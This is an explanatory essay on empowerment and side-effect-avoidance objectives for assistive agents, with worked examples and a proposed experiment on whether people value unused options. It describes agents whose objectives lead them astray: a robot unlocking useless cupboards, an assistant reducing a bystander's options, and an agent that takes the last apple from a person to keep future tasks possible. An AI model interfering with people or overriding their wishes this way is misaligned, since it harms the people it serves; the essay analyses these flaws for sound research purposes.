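Empowerment doesn't measure how good the reachable states are, so an agent can increase it by adding options nobody wants. Suppose a person has one open exit, and a robot can unlock either the kitchen or two broom cupboards. Unlocking the kitchen gives the person two places to go, which is 1 bit of empowerment. Unlocking the cupboards gives them three, or about 1.58 bits. A robot that maximizes only empowerment will unlock the cupboards, even if the person wants the kitchen nine times out of ten. The robot in the lunar-lander and block experiments avoided this kind of error largely because the person's goal could be almost anywhere.

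An empowering assistant would also frustrate people who want fewer options. A dieter may want someone to take the cake away, but removing it lowers the dieter's empowerment, so the assistant has a reason to leave it there unless the designer adds an exception for such requests.

An assistant that helps one person can reduce another person's options. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes an assistant rewarded in training for helping one user while a bystander shares the same space. The bystander's different actions led to different futures when the user had no help, but they all led to the same future once the assistant had learned to help. Adding the bystander's empowerment to the reward would give the assistant a reason to avoid this, but the designer would then have to decide how much each person's options should count.

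*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes a related method that discourages an agent from making future tasks impossible. The agent receives an extra reward based on how well it could carry out other tasks after the current one. Each of these tasks is to reach a state chosen uniformly from all those someone might want the agent to reach. The designer makes the extra reward as large as possible while still letting the agent finish its current task. If the only future task is to return to the starting state, the method becomes a simple penalty for irreversible actions.

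Suppose there are ten future destinations, and the extra reward totals 5 if the agent can still reach all of them. Permanently blocking the doorway to one reduces the extra reward by 0.5, so the agent will do it if that gains it more than 0.5 on its current task. The reduction is the same for a kitchen as for a broom cupboard. A designer could give more weight to the destinations people are likely to want, but would then need to learn what people want, which the method was meant to avoid.

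This objective can also give the agent a reason to interfere. If someone is about to eat the last apple, all future tasks that involve the apple will soon be impossible, so the agent may get more reward by taking the apple away. To prevent this, the designer has to not count losses that would have happened without the agent.

These objectives reward an agent for keeping options open whether or not anyone uses them, but the usual justification is instrumental. The designer doesn't know what people will want, so keeping many things possible is a reasonable precaution. An agent's success under such an objective is therefore no evidence that people value options for their own sake.

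### Comparing clips with an unused option

None of these studies asked people to compare two outcomes that differed only in an option nobody would use. The delivery game could supply such a comparison. Two clips would show the same total reward and end equally far from the destination, but one would end at a junction with a second, slower road. Participants would know that roads never close. A model that counts only collected rewards predicts that people would choose each clip equally often. The regret-based model predicts the same, because the best route from each ending is equally good.

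If people consistently preferred the junction, they might value having the second road, or they might not trust themselves to spot the best route. Marking the best route on the screen would address the second possibility. The experimenter should also include pairs in which the second road is faster, to check that participants notice it.

Researchers could first search the 1,812 publicly available comparisons from the original game for pairs with equal regret but different numbers of ways out. But participants in that study had learned that the aim was to maximise the van's earnings, and someone following that instruction would have ignored any liking for junctions. In a new experiment, researchers should instead ask participants which van they would rather be driving.
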